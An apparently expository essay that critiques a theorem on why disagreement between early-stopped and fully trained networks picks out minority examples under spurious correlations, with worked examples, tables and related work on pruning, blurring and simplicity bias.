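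The selected images are also hard to classify. On ImageNet, the accuracy of unpruned networks was 76.8% overall but 39.8% on the images selected at 90% pruning. On CelebA, their accuracy on the selected images was about 50%, which is less informative because with only two classes, one of the two predictions must be wrong whenever they differ. The paper also reports that the selected images make up 16.2% of CelebA, which is inconsistent with its other figures. If the networks got half of those images wrong, those errors alone would make up 8% of the dataset, but the overall error rate was only 5% to 6%.

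A follow-up comes closer to the claim about minority groups. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, used the same CelebA task as LaBonte and colleagues. They added a score that ranks every image. If $b_i$ unpruned networks and $v_i$ pruned networks assign the image to class $i$, the score is

$$d = \sum_i |b_i - v_i|$$

With 30 networks on each side, $d/60$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of votes. For example, if 24 unpruned networks and 9 pruned ones predict "blond", then $d$ is 30 and the distance is 0.5. A user keeps the images with the highest scores, much as SELF does, but Hooker and colleagues wanted a manageable set for human auditors to inspect and didn't retrain the network on it.

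CelebA labels each face with 40 attributes. Attributes that were underrepresented in the training set made up a larger share of the selected images than of the training set. This is evidence that disagreement between a network and a restricted version of it picks out rare kinds of example without labels. The result came three years before the SELF paper, which doesn't cite it.

An attribute is not the same as a group, though. A rare attribute need not conflict with the label in the way that being male does for blond faces, and Hooker and colleagues don't report the share of blond men among the selected images. Their error rates allow a rough estimate. The table below compares unpruned networks with networks that had 95% of their weights pruned, and multiplies the change by the number of test images in each group:

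| Group | Error, unpruned | Error, pruned | Test images | Net new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 62.7% | 67.9% | 180 | 9 |
| Blond women | 19.1% | 26.8% | 2,480 | 191 |
| Non-blond men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 7,535 | 35 |
| Non-blond women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 9,767 | 26 |

Blond men account for about 3.6% of the net new errors and 0.9% of the test images, an enrichment of 4. Blond women have an enrichment of 6 and account for nearly three quarters of the new errors. Net errors undercount disagreements, because each error that pruning fixes cancels one that it introduces. Still, the estimate suggests that pruning affected the rarer class as a whole and not blond men in particular. The CelebA result for early-stop disagreement has the same ambiguity.

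Hooker and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, in which the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women. A false positive here is a non-blond person classified as blond, so the increase for men reflects errors on non-blond men, who make up 41% of the training set. The rate for men was very low to begin with, and its increase doesn't show that pruning hurt the rare group most.

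The claim to be first is therefore too broad if "worst-group data" includes rare attributes in general. A narrower claim is still consistent with the pruning studies. LaBonte and colleagues measured what share of the examples selected by disagreement belonged to specific worst groups, each defined by a class and a spurious feature. They did this for text as well as images, and used an early checkpoint instead of a pruned network.

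Later work on pruning supports the idea behind using disagreement. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) applied four pruning methods to networks trained on chest X-rays and on images of skin lesions. Performance on the rarer classes generally fell earlier and further as they removed more weights. With random pruning, however, performance fell rapidly on common and rare classes alike, so the way a network is weakened probably affects which examples its disagreements pick out. The study gives no enrichment figure because it measured performance losses for each class rather than the makeup of a selected set.

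### Comparing predictions on clean and blurred images

Disagreements can also come from a single network. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) ran one fully trained network on each Waterbirds training image twice, first unchanged and then strongly blurred. The method flags an image if the predicted class changes. It uses no early checkpoint, so it doesn't need group-labeled data to choose one.

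Kumar's explanation is that a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", handles the majority images, while the network has to memorize each minority image from its details. Blurring destroys fine detail but keeps coarse shapes and colors, so it should change predictions on memorized images more often. The flag rates fit this account:

| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
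| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flagged 462 images in total, of which 169 were minority images. Its recall was 70.4%, its precision was 36.6%, and its enrichment was 7.3.

Comparing the precision or enrichment of early-stop disagreement and Kumar's method on Waterbirds means little, because the first was measured on a held-out pool with 50% minority images and the second on a training set with 5%. Early-stop disagreement has the higher precision (67%) and the lower enrichment (1.3). If Kumar's method flagged the same percentage of each group in the held-out pool as in the training set, its precision would rise to 92% and its enrichment would fall to 1.8.

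The ratio of selection rates depends less on the makeup of the pool. Kumar's method flagged minority images at 11 times the rate of majority images. Minority images made up two thirds of the set that early-stop disagreement selected from an evenly split pool, so it selected them at about twice the rate of majority images.

Even this comparison isn't fair, because Kumar tested early-stop disagreement on images that the network had trained on. If the flags detect memorization, they may work much less well on held-out images, which the network hasn't memorized. Disagreement between networks has the opposite limitation. Hooker and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that if two networks both fit the training set perfectly, they must predict the same classes on it, so their method needs other data.

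Kumar's results come from a single run on one dataset with one blur setting. Preliminary experiments suggested that the signal is weaker at earlier checkpoints, as the memorization account predicts, but Kumar left a systematic test for later.

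## The theorem that minority examples show more disagreement

On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, early-stop disagreement favors minority examples more than a preference for one class could explain. LaBonte and colleagues offer a theorem about a simplified last layer as a "proof-of-concept" for this effect. Under the theorem, the two networks disagree more on a minority example than on a majority example whose features are equally strong, regardless of which network relies more on the spurious feature.

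### The setting

There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Both networks give an input $x$ a score of the form

$$f(x) = \alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x) + \beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}(x) + \sum_k \phi^k_{\text{junk}}(x)$$

and a positive score favors class $+1$. This is close to the toy network from the first section, but the core and spurious features can now have any size, and the junk features stand for everything else that feeds into the score. The theorem has four premises:

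1. The labels contain no errors, so $y$ is always the sign of $\phi_{\text{core}}$.
2. The two networks have the same features, and differ only in the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are positive.
3. The sum $\alpha + \beta$ is the same in both networks.
4. The probability of class $+1$ is $(b f(x) + 1)/2$, a linear function of the score. The constant $b$ is positive and small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1.

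The final network has weights $\alpha_{\text{erm}}$ and $\beta_{\text{erm}}$, and the early network has weights $\alpha_{\text{reg}}$ and $\beta_{\text{reg}}$, where "reg" stands for "regularized". The differences are $\Delta\alpha = \alpha_{\text{erm}} - \alpha_{\text{reg}}$ and $\Delta\beta = \beta_{\text{erm}} - \beta_{\text{reg}}$.

A minority example has $y\phi_{\text{sp}} < 0$, meaning that its spurious feature points to the wrong class, and a majority example has $y\phi_{\text{sp}} > 0$. Take one of each, with the same label, the same $\phi_{\text{core}}$, the same $|\phi_{\text{sp}}|$ and the same junk total. Then

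$$\mathrm{TV}(x_{\min}) - \mathrm{TV}(x_{\text{maj}}) = b \,\min(|\phi_{\text{core}}|, |\phi_{\text{sp}}|)\,|\beta_{\text{erm}} - \beta_{\text{reg}}|$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ is the total variation distance between the two networks' predictions on $x$. The right-hand side is positive whenever the two networks give the spurious feature different weights.

### The proof

With two classes, the total variation distance is the change in the probability of either class. Premise 4 turns this into a difference between scores:

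$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \left|\frac{b f_{\text{erm}}(x) + 1}{2} - \frac{b f_{\text{reg}}(x) + 1}{2}\right| = \frac{b}{2}\,|f_{\text{erm}}(x) - f_{\text{reg}}(x)|$$

The junk terms are the same in both networks, so they cancel:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \frac{b}{2}\,|\Delta\alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x) + \Delta\beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}(x)|$$

The paper has a minus sign between these two terms, which is a slip. If it were correct, the next step would produce $\phi_{\text{core}} + \phi_{\text{sp}}$, and the majority example would show more disagreement. With the plus sign, premise 3 gives $\Delta\alpha = -\Delta\beta$, and therefore

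$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \frac{b}{2}\,|\Delta\beta|\,|\phi_{\text{core}}(x) - \phi_{\text{sp}}(x)|$$

Let $u = |\phi_{\text{core}}|$ and $v = |\phi_{\text{sp}}|$. The two features are $u + v$ apart in the minority example, where their signs differ, and $|u - v|$ apart in the majority example, where their signs match. Since $u + v - |u - v| = 2\min(u, v)$, the gap between the two distances is $b \min(u, v)\,|\Delta\beta|$, as the theorem states.

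If the sum of the weights is fixed, training can only shift weight between the bird and the background. For a waterbird on water, both features push the score up, so a gain in one weight partly offsets a loss in the other. For a waterbird on land, the features push in opposite directions, so reducing the background's weight and increasing the bird's weight both raise the score.

Two of the matching conditions are unnecessary. The junk terms cancel within each example, so the two examples don't need the same junk total. They don't need the same label either, because only the relative sign of the two features matters.

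The theorem depends on the premise of error-free labels. Suppose someone labels a landbird on land "waterbird". By the definition above, it is a minority example because its background doesn't match its label. But its two features agree, so the networks disagree on it only as much as on a majority example.

### A worked example

Let $b = 0.2$, and let the weights $(\alpha, \beta)$ be $(1, 3)$ in the early network and $(2, 2)$ in the final one. Both images show waterbirds, with $|\phi_{\text{core}}| = 1$, $|\phi_{\text{sp}}| = 0.5$ and no junk.

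| Image | Early score | Early probability | Final score | Final probability | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Waterbird on water | 2.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The gap is 0.10, which matches the formula's value of $0.2 \times 0.5 \times |2 - 3|$. The early network gets the waterbird on land wrong and the final one gets it right.

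Swapping the two networks makes the weights go from $(2, 2)$ to $(1, 3)$, so the network relies more on the background as it trains. The final network, rather than the early one, now misclassifies the waterbird on land, but both distances stay the same. Selecting the early network's errors would miss this image, while ranking by disagreement places it as high as before.

The minority example's distance is three times the majority example's. This ratio is $(u + v)/|u - v|$, so it depends on the features, not on the weights or $b$. If the background feature were only a tenth as strong as the bird feature, the ratio would be 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2. The theorem guarantees a clear separation only when the two features are about equally strong.

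### When the sum of the weights changes

LaBonte and colleagues justify the fixed sum on the grounds that early stopping makes little difference to accuracy on data like the training data. They cite *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, in which Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on small images. Test error kept falling as they added hidden units, even after the networks were large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Neyshabur and colleagues compared test errors with and without early stopping, but they did not compare weights.

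We can infer little about the sum of the weights from accuracy. If there is no junk, doubling both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ doubles the sum and leaves every predicted class unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues note that when a network can classify all its training data correctly, minimizing cross-entropy requires scaling the weights up "toward infinity". They modified the loss to avoid this.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier can get every training example right, the size of its weight vector grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of training steps, while its direction converges. By this rule, the weights would grow by about 30% between step 1,500 and step 15,000, which are roughly the 10% checkpoint and the end of training on Waterbirds. The real growth may be smaller, because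 LaBonte and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training and used weight decay, which shrinks the weights.

It is therefore worth asking what happens without premise 3. The calculations from here on are not in the paper, but they need only a line or two of algebra. The score changes by $|\Delta\alpha\,u - \Delta\beta\,v|$ on the minority example and by $|\Delta\alpha\,u + \Delta\beta\,v|$ on the majority one. Squaring both and subtracting gives

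$$(\Delta\alpha\,u - \Delta\beta\,v)^2 - (\Delta\alpha\,u + \Delta\beta\,v)^2 = -4\,\Delta\alpha\,\Delta\beta\,u v$$

The minority example's score therefore changes more than the majority example's if and only if $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta\beta$ have opposite signs, so that one feature gains weight and the other loses it. The gap in total variation distance is then $b\min(|\Delta\alpha|\,u, |\Delta\beta|\,v)$, which reduces to the theorem's formula when the sum is fixed. If both weights grow or both shrink, the gap is the same size, but the majority example's score changes more.

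Opposite signs are also a more natural condition than a fixed sum, which depends on the units of the features. In the worked example, measuring the bird feature in units half as large would double $\phi_{\text{core}}$ and halve $\alpha$. The weights would then go from $(0.5, 3)$ in the early-stopped network to $(1, 2)$ in the fully trained one, and their sum from 3.5 to 3, although neither network would have changed. The signs of $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta\beta$ are the same in any units.

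The next table shows how several changes in the weights affect a matched pair with $u = v = 1$ and no junk. The last two columns drop premise 4 and use the logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$, the two-class form of softmax.

| Weights, early to final | Score change, minority | Score change, majority | Probability change, minority | Probability change, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) to (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
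| (1, 2) to (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| (1, 2) to (2, 4) | 1 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| (1, 1.1) to (2, 2.2) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| (1, 2) to (3, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the weights double from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$, the majority score moves three times as far as the minority score, but the minority probability still changes more because the majority probability is already 0.95 and has little room to rise. This effect isn't always enough to make the theorem's conclusion hold. In the fourth row the weights also double, but the two features nearly cancel in the minority example, so its score stays close to zero in both networks. In the last row they cancel equally in both networks, so the minority example's score doesn't change and no distance between predictions could detect it.

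Doubling both weights is an extreme case of a common pattern. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) reports simulations of linear classifiers in which the direction of the weights settles long before their size stops growing. It also proves that the weights roughly align with their final direction early in training. Two checkpoints taken after that point would differ mainly in scale.

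If the two networks' logits differ only in scale, the networks predict the same class for every input, and the disagreement score depends only on how confident the final network is. The final network alone would therefore give the same ranking of inputs. If its logits are twice the early network's, the total variation distance is highest for inputs where it gives its predicted class a probability of about 0.89.

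Experiments are needed to show which row is closest to real training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes the core feature as continuing to grow while the spurious one persists, which would put real training near the second row.

### Logistic probabilities

Premise 4 is a reasonable approximation only for scores near zero. The straight line that best matches the logistic function there has $b = 0.5$. At a score of 2, this line reaches a probability of 1, while the logistic function gives 0.88.

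If the other premises hold and there is no junk, replacing the straight line with the logistic function doesn't change the theorem's conclusion. The minority score has magnitude $|\alpha u - \beta v|$, so it is always closer to zero than the majority score, $\alpha u + \beta v$. The minority score also changes more between the two networks, and because the logistic function is steepest at zero, the same change in score has a larger effect on the output there.

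Junk can reverse this, even when it is the same for both examples and in both networks. In the worked example, the weights go from $(1, 3)$ to $(2, 2)$. If we add a junk total of −3 to both waterbirds and use the logistic function, the minority example's probability rises by 0.09, from 0.03 to 0.12, and the majority example's rises by 0.12, from 0.38 to 0.50. The majority example now shows more disagreement.

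A constant in the last layer has the same effect as this junk, but the theorem's formula leaves it out. A network trained on few waterbirds would probably learn a negative constant, because that lowers the score of every input. The theorem's conclusion is therefore less certain for examples from a rare class, such as blond men in CelebA.

### KL divergence in place of total variation

SELF normally ranks examples by KL divergence, which the theorem doesn't cover. LaBonte and colleagues argue that using total variation distance in the theorem is "empirically justified" because SELF works about as well with either measure. The table gives worst-group accuracy after finetuning, with the standard deviation over three runs. It also includes their results for randomly selected examples.

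| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, KL divergence | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| Disagreement, total variation | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 72.9 ± 3.4 | 78.6 ± 2.8 | 66.3 ± 2.3 |
| Random | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |

With the theorem's distance, selecting examples by disagreement beats random selection by about one point of accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, which is less than the spread between runs, and does worse than random selection on the other two datasets. These results measure accuracy rather than the share of minority examples selected, so they don't directly test whether either distance ranks minority examples higher.

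The theorem can fail for KL divergence even when all four premises hold. Let $b = 0.2$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, and let the weights go from $(2.8, 3)$ to $(4.8, 1)$. The minority example's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.97, and the majority example's from 0.81 to 0.99. Total variation distance is 0.22 for the minority example and 0.18 for the majority one, consistent with the theorem. But $\mathrm{KL}(\text{early} \,\|\, \text{final})$ is 0.34 for the minority example and 0.40 for the majority one. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{final} \,\|\, \text{early})$ is slightly larger for the minority example, at 0.19 compared with 0.17.

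Swapping the two networks has the same effect as swapping the arguments of the KL divergence. If the weights go from $(4.8, 1)$ to $(2.8, 3)$ instead, the majority example has the larger divergence when the final network is the first argument. The theorem is attractive mainly because it holds whichever network relies more on the spurious feature, but KL divergence doesn't have this property in general.

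In other cases KL divergence does better than total variation distance. In the example with a junk total of −3, total variation distance ranks the majority example first. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{final} \,\|\, \text{early})$ ranks the minority example first, with 0.08 against 0.03, because the minority example's probability rises fourfold, from 0.03 to 0.12. This may partly explain why KL divergence works better on CelebA, where few people are blond and a network may give blond men very low probabilities. Balancing the classes during ERM would weaken the effect.

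### Features and junk that change during training

Premise 2 holds exactly for dropout disagreement, because dropout acts only on the last layer and doesn't change the features. For early stopping, it holds only approximately. LaBonte and colleagues defend the approximation by citing evidence that networks learn their features early in training, including *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020).

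Fort and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. If the kernel stayed constant, the network would behave like a linear model with fixed features. In their image classifiers, the kernel changed rapidly for the first few epochs and then kept changing at a steady rate. When they froze the kernel at various points and trained the resulting linear model from there, it matched the fully trained network only if they waited until 15% to 45% of the way through training.

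This supports the premise better for a checkpoint at 50% of training than for one at 10%, and SELF can use either. However, Fort and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while the networks in the SELF experiments were pretrained on large collections of images or text. The pretrained networks' features may have had less left to change.

In the theorem, junk features also have no weights of their own, so they add the same amount to both networks' scores. This assumption may not hold. According to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize the minority training points to reach zero training error, for example by using noise in the features. A network that memorizes more as it trains will give more weight to junk when fully trained than at an early checkpoint.

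If the junk total changes by $\Delta J$ between the two networks, the minority score in the worked example changes by $1.5 + \Delta J$ and the majority score by $0.5 + \Delta J$. When $\Delta J$ is below −1, the majority score changes more. If $\Delta J$ is random, with mean zero and the same variance in both groups, the average squared change is still larger for minority examples, but many majority examples will change more than minority ones.

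Dropout meets premise 2 but not premise 3. Standard dropout with probability 0.5 sets each value to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise. If the last layer has one input for the bird and one for the background, there are four equally likely outcomes. In two of them, dropout removes only one input, so the weights change in opposite directions and the minority score moves more. In the other two, it removes both or doubles both, and the majority score moves more. On average, the two scores move equally far. Any preference for minority examples must then come from the logistic function, because minority scores are closer to zero.

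### From a matched pair to the top of a ranking

SELF ranks the whole pool, so a minority example competes with every majority example and not just with its matched counterpart.

Under the theorem's premises, the disagreement score is proportional to $|\phi_{\text{core}} - \phi_{\text{sp}}|$. This difference is 1.5 for the minority image in the worked example. A majority image with an unusually clear bird, say $\phi_{\text{core}} = 2.5$ and $\phi_{\text{sp}} = 0.5$, has a difference of 2 and ranks higher. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two images don't have equally strong features.

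In the same formula, the weights only multiply every score by the same number. If the premises held, any early checkpoint whose weights differ from the final ones would therefore select the same examples, and there would be no reason to tune the checkpoint for selection.

How many minority examples rank at the top also depends on how common they are and how widely the scores spread. Suppose the change in score is normally distributed around 1.5 for minority examples and 0.5 for majority ones, as in the worked example. The spread comes from junk and from differences in feature strength. SELF selects the 100 examples with the largest changes from a pool of 10,000.

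| Minority examples in the pool | Selected, standard deviation 0.5 | Selected, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 95 |
| 100 | 32 | 8.5 |

A random selection would contain 50 minority examples in the first row and one in the second. The gap between the group averages is the same in all four cases, but when minority examples are rare and the spread is wide, more than 90% of the selected set comes from the majority. The real Waterbirds pool resembles the first row, but minority images made up only 67% of the set selected from it, so the signal in Waterbirds is probably weaker than in this illustration.

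A result about whole groups would be more useful than one about pairs, and *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) contains one. Under its assumptions, when a class's majority group is much larger than its minority groups, the network's output early in training nearly separates the majority from the minorities with high probability. This supports grouping examples by their early predictions, but because the result concerns a single early network, it doesn't show that the change between two checkpoints separates the groups.

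### Which groups the theorem calls minority

The theorem defines a minority example by the sign of $y\phi_{\text{sp}}$, and not by how rare its group is or how badly ERM does on it. On Waterbirds, this gives the same two groups that ERM does worst on. The match breaks down elsewhere if the sign of $\phi_{\text{sp}}$ follows the direction of the correlation in the training data:

| Dataset | Groups with $y\phi_{\text{sp}} < 0$ | Share of training set | Worst group among them |
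|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 5.0% | yes |
| CelebA | non-blond women, blond men | 44.9% | yes |
| CivilComments | neutral with identity, toxic without identity | 38.3% | no |

MultiNLI has three classes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

In CelebA's training set, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so being a woman is evidence for the label "blond". Non-blond women are therefore minority examples under the theorem, although they are the largest group in the dataset. In the held-out pool, they outnumber blond men by 47 to 1. A method that selected randomly from only the theorem's minority examples would produce a set with 2.1% blond men.

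This is close to the 2% that early-stop disagreement selected. The theorem could therefore be right about CelebA and still be of little help in finding blond men. But a preference for blond people in general would explain the 2% equally well. Counting the non-blond women in the selected set would help tell these explanations apart, because the theorem predicts many of them and a preference for blond people predicts few.

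In CivilComments, the worst group is toxic comments that mention an identity, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in this group. For a matched pair of toxic comments, the theorem therefore predicts less disagreement on the one that mentions an identity. Early-stop disagreement still raised the worst group's share from 7% to 24%, so the increase needs another explanation. For example, disagreement may be higher on toxic comments in general.

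This matters because CivilComments is the dataset on which worst-group accuracy falls during training. LaBonte and colleagues present the theorem as showing that disagreement helps even then, since the theorem holds whichever network relies more on the spurious feature. The theorem's minority examples do still show more disagreement when the networks' roles are swapped, but on CivilComments those aren't the examples on which the network does worst.

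## How reliance on core and spurious features changes during training

In the theorem, an early and a final network differ only in how much weight they give to the core and spurious features. Disagreement favors minority examples most reliably if one weight rises during training while the other falls. The usual reason to expect this is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones.

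If land and water are easier to tell apart than birds, simplicity bias predicts two phases of training on Waterbirds:

1. The network learns the background. Its accuracy rises to nearly 100% on the majority groups and falls toward zero on the minority groups.
2. The network learns the bird. Its accuracy rises on the minority groups and barely changes on the majority groups.

A checkpoint from the end of the first phase would be ideal for SELF, because nearly all of its disagreements with the final network would be on minority images.

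Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, looked for this order in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they recorded the network's average score for landbirds on land, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The background-only score leveled off much sooner than the bird-only score. This fits the first phase, but it comes from a single majority group and doesn't show that reliance on the background falls later.

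### A dataset with adjustable features

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested the usual account on artificial data. Each input is a list whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is a function of some entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a function of other entries and equals the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining entries are noise. The two features are unrelated when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the equivalent value for Waterbirds is 0.95.

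They used two kinds of function, each of which gets harder to learn as the number of entries $d$ grows:

- A parity function is the product of $d$ entries. Flipping any one of them flips the answer, so knowing only some of the entries is no help. The difficulty grows exponentially with $d$.
- A staircase function is the sign of $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d$. A network can learn it one term at a time, and the difficulty grows only polynomially. Its training curves look more like those of real datasets.

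The experiments used two-layer networks with 100 hidden units, trained mostly on fresh examples at every step so that they couldn't memorize. The measure of reliance on a feature was its correlation with the network's predictions on data where the two features were unrelated.

With a 4-entry spurious parity, a 10-entry core parity and $\lambda = 0.9$, training went through the two expected phases. With staircase functions of 7 and 14 entries, the network learned both features at the same time. The usual order therefore depends on how the features are built, not just on one being simpler than the other.

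The network learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or $\lambda$ was larger. Increasing $\lambda$ made little difference up to about 0.8, after which training times rose sharply. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly when it had unlimited data.

Learning the spurious feature delays learning of the core feature by shrinking its gradient. If the majority group makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, a network that uses only the spurious feature minimizes its loss by giving probability $\lambda$ to the class that feature indicates. Each example's gradient is proportional to the probability on the wrong class, which is $1-\lambda$ for majority examples and $\lambda$ for minority ones. Weighted by group size, each group contributes $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, for a total of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. The total is $1/2$ when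 the features are unrelated, so learning the spurious feature multiplies the gradient for the core feature by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ this factor is 0.19, and half of the remaining gradient comes from the 5% of examples in the minority group.

### Separate units and persistent weights

The hidden units split into two groups. Almost all the units that learned the spurious entries early continued to depend on them, while other units gradually learned the core entries. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found a similar split in image networks by retraining the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. On Waterbirds, 135 units had substantial weights for the core feature and 72 for the spurious feature, with only 6 in both sets. On CelebA, the numbers were 149, 134 and 12.

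This supports writing the score as a core part plus a spurious part, as the theorem does. The evidence that both checkpoints share the same features is more mixed. In the Boolean networks, the units for the core feature developed late, so an early checkpoint may not have that feature yet. In pretrained networks, a new last layer can often recover the core feature from the start of training, which makes shared features more plausible for SELF. But *Complexity Matters* reports that pretrained networks relied little on the spurious feature throughout training, so the first phase may be weak or absent in the networks SELF uses.

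The evidence gives the least support to the premise that the weights have a fixed sum. At high $\lambda$, the spurious units kept large weights in both layers long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large weights. The spurious weights shrank only when $\lambda$ was low, around 0.6. If the core weight grows while the spurious weight stays the same, the theorem's gap between minority and majority examples is zero.

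A small model in the paper helps to show how much this matters. Suppose the core feature adds $\gamma_{\text{core}}$ to the score of the correct class, and the spurious feature adds $\gamma_{\text{sp}}$ on majority examples and subtracts it on minority ones. With the logistic function $\sigma$, the average loss is

$$L = -\lambda \ln \sigma(\gamma_{\text{core}} + \gamma_{\text{sp}}) - (1-\lambda)\ln \sigma(\gamma_{\text{core}} - \gamma_{\text{sp}})$$

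For a given $\gamma_{\text{core}}$, setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma_{\text{sp}}$ to zero gives

$$\lambda\,(1 - p_{\text{maj}}) = (1-\lambda)\,(1 - p_{\text{min}})$$

where $p_{\text{maj}}$ and $p_{\text{min}}$ are the probabilities of the correct class in the two groups. Before the network learns the core feature, the best $\gamma_{\text{sp}}$ is $\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$. The paper states that it goes to zero as $\gamma_{\text{core}}$ grows without limit, but the condition above implies that it only falls to half its starting value.

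Although the paper doesn't derive this, the condition implies that the probability of error on minority examples is always $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the probability of error on majority examples. The change in minority error between any two checkpoints is therefore the same multiple of the change in majority error. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the multiple is 19. The table compares several checkpoints with a final network that has $\gamma_{\text{core}} = 5$.

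| $\gamma_{\text{core}}$ at checkpoint | Best $\gamma_{\text{sp}}$ | $p_{\text{maj}}$ | $p_{\text{min}}$ | Total variation, majority | Total variation, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.039 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.021 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.009 | 0.16 |

If $\gamma_{\text{sp}}$ instead stays at 2.94 while $\gamma_{\text{core}}$ grows from 0 to 5, the minority probability still changes by 0.84, while the majority probability changes by only 0.05 because it starts near 1. Persistent spurious weights therefore undermine the theorem's proof without necessarily removing the signal.

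The pattern is much less clear in real images. On Waterbirds, SELF selected minority images at only about twice the rate of majority images. Images within a group vary a lot, and a pretrained network may never rely on the background as heavily as this model does.

### When there is no purely spurious phase

Methods such as Just Train Twice need an early network that has learned the spurious feature but not yet the core one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel built two datasets on which no checkpoint is like this:

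- The first uses staircase functions of 10 entries (spurious) and 14 entries (core), with $\lambda = 0.9$ and 60,000 examples.
- The second uses composite pictures with $\lambda = 0.95$. The core feature is cat or dog, and the spurious feature is truck or car.

At each epoch, Just Train Twice and SPARE, a method that clusters early predictions, were used to guess which examples were in the minority. Each guess was scored by the Jaccard index, the number of examples in both the guess and the true minority divided by the number in either. Every score was below 0.5. Retraining with extra weight on the examples in the best guess gave a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the pictures, where random guessing would get 50%.

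On the staircase data, retraining the last layer with balanced groups raised the correlation with the core feature from 0.56 to 0.62, which shows that the networks had still learned useful features. The debiasing methods ended with correlations between −0.31 and 0.28 because they identified the minority examples poorly.

Finding minority examples by disagreement is also hard in this case, because both weights can grow together. In *Complexity Matters*, minority examples tended to rank higher by disagreement, but it was hard to know how many to select without knowing the spurious feature. All the methods tested selected poorly on the real datasets. Qiu, Kuang and Goel also question whether those datasets fit the two-feature picture. In MultiNLI, for example, removing a negation can change what the sentence means, so the "spurious" word is part of the content that the classifier has to take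 into account.

### Learning speed at the start

Fazla and Hashemi proved a condition under which a network leans on the spurious feature from its first steps. Let $y$ be the label and $a$ the class that the spurious feature indicates, both $+1$ or $-1$. As before, $a = y$ in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. They make four main assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide, so its neural tangent kernel stays constant during training.
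- Its outputs average zero before training.
- Separate sets of parameters process the core and spurious features, and their outputs add up.
- The features are equally strong in every example. The kernel between examples $i$ and $j$ is $k_{\text{core}}\,y_i y_j + k_{\text{sp}}\,a_i a_j$, where the two constants are the feature strengths.

Before training, each example has an average gradient of size $1/2$ toward its own label. All examples push the core part in the same direction. They push the spurious part in opposite directions, and the net push is $\lambda - (1-\lambda) = 2\lambda - 1$. The margin $m$, which is $y$ times the score, therefore starts to change at the rate

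$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{1}{2}\left(k_{\text{core}} \pm k_{\text{sp}}(2\lambda - 1)\right)$$

with a plus sign for majority examples and a minus sign for minority ones. If $k_{\text{sp}}(2\lambda-1)$ is larger than $k_{\text{core}}$, the expected margin on minority examples falls below zero and stays there for some initial period. The network then does worse on them than a coin flip, while it already does better than one on the majority.

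Group counts show how strict the condition is on real data. The last two columns below give how many times stronger the spurious feature must be than the core feature. As in the theorem on disagreement, minority examples are those whose spurious feature points to the wrong class.

| Dataset | Features agree | Ratio needed | Ratio needed with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
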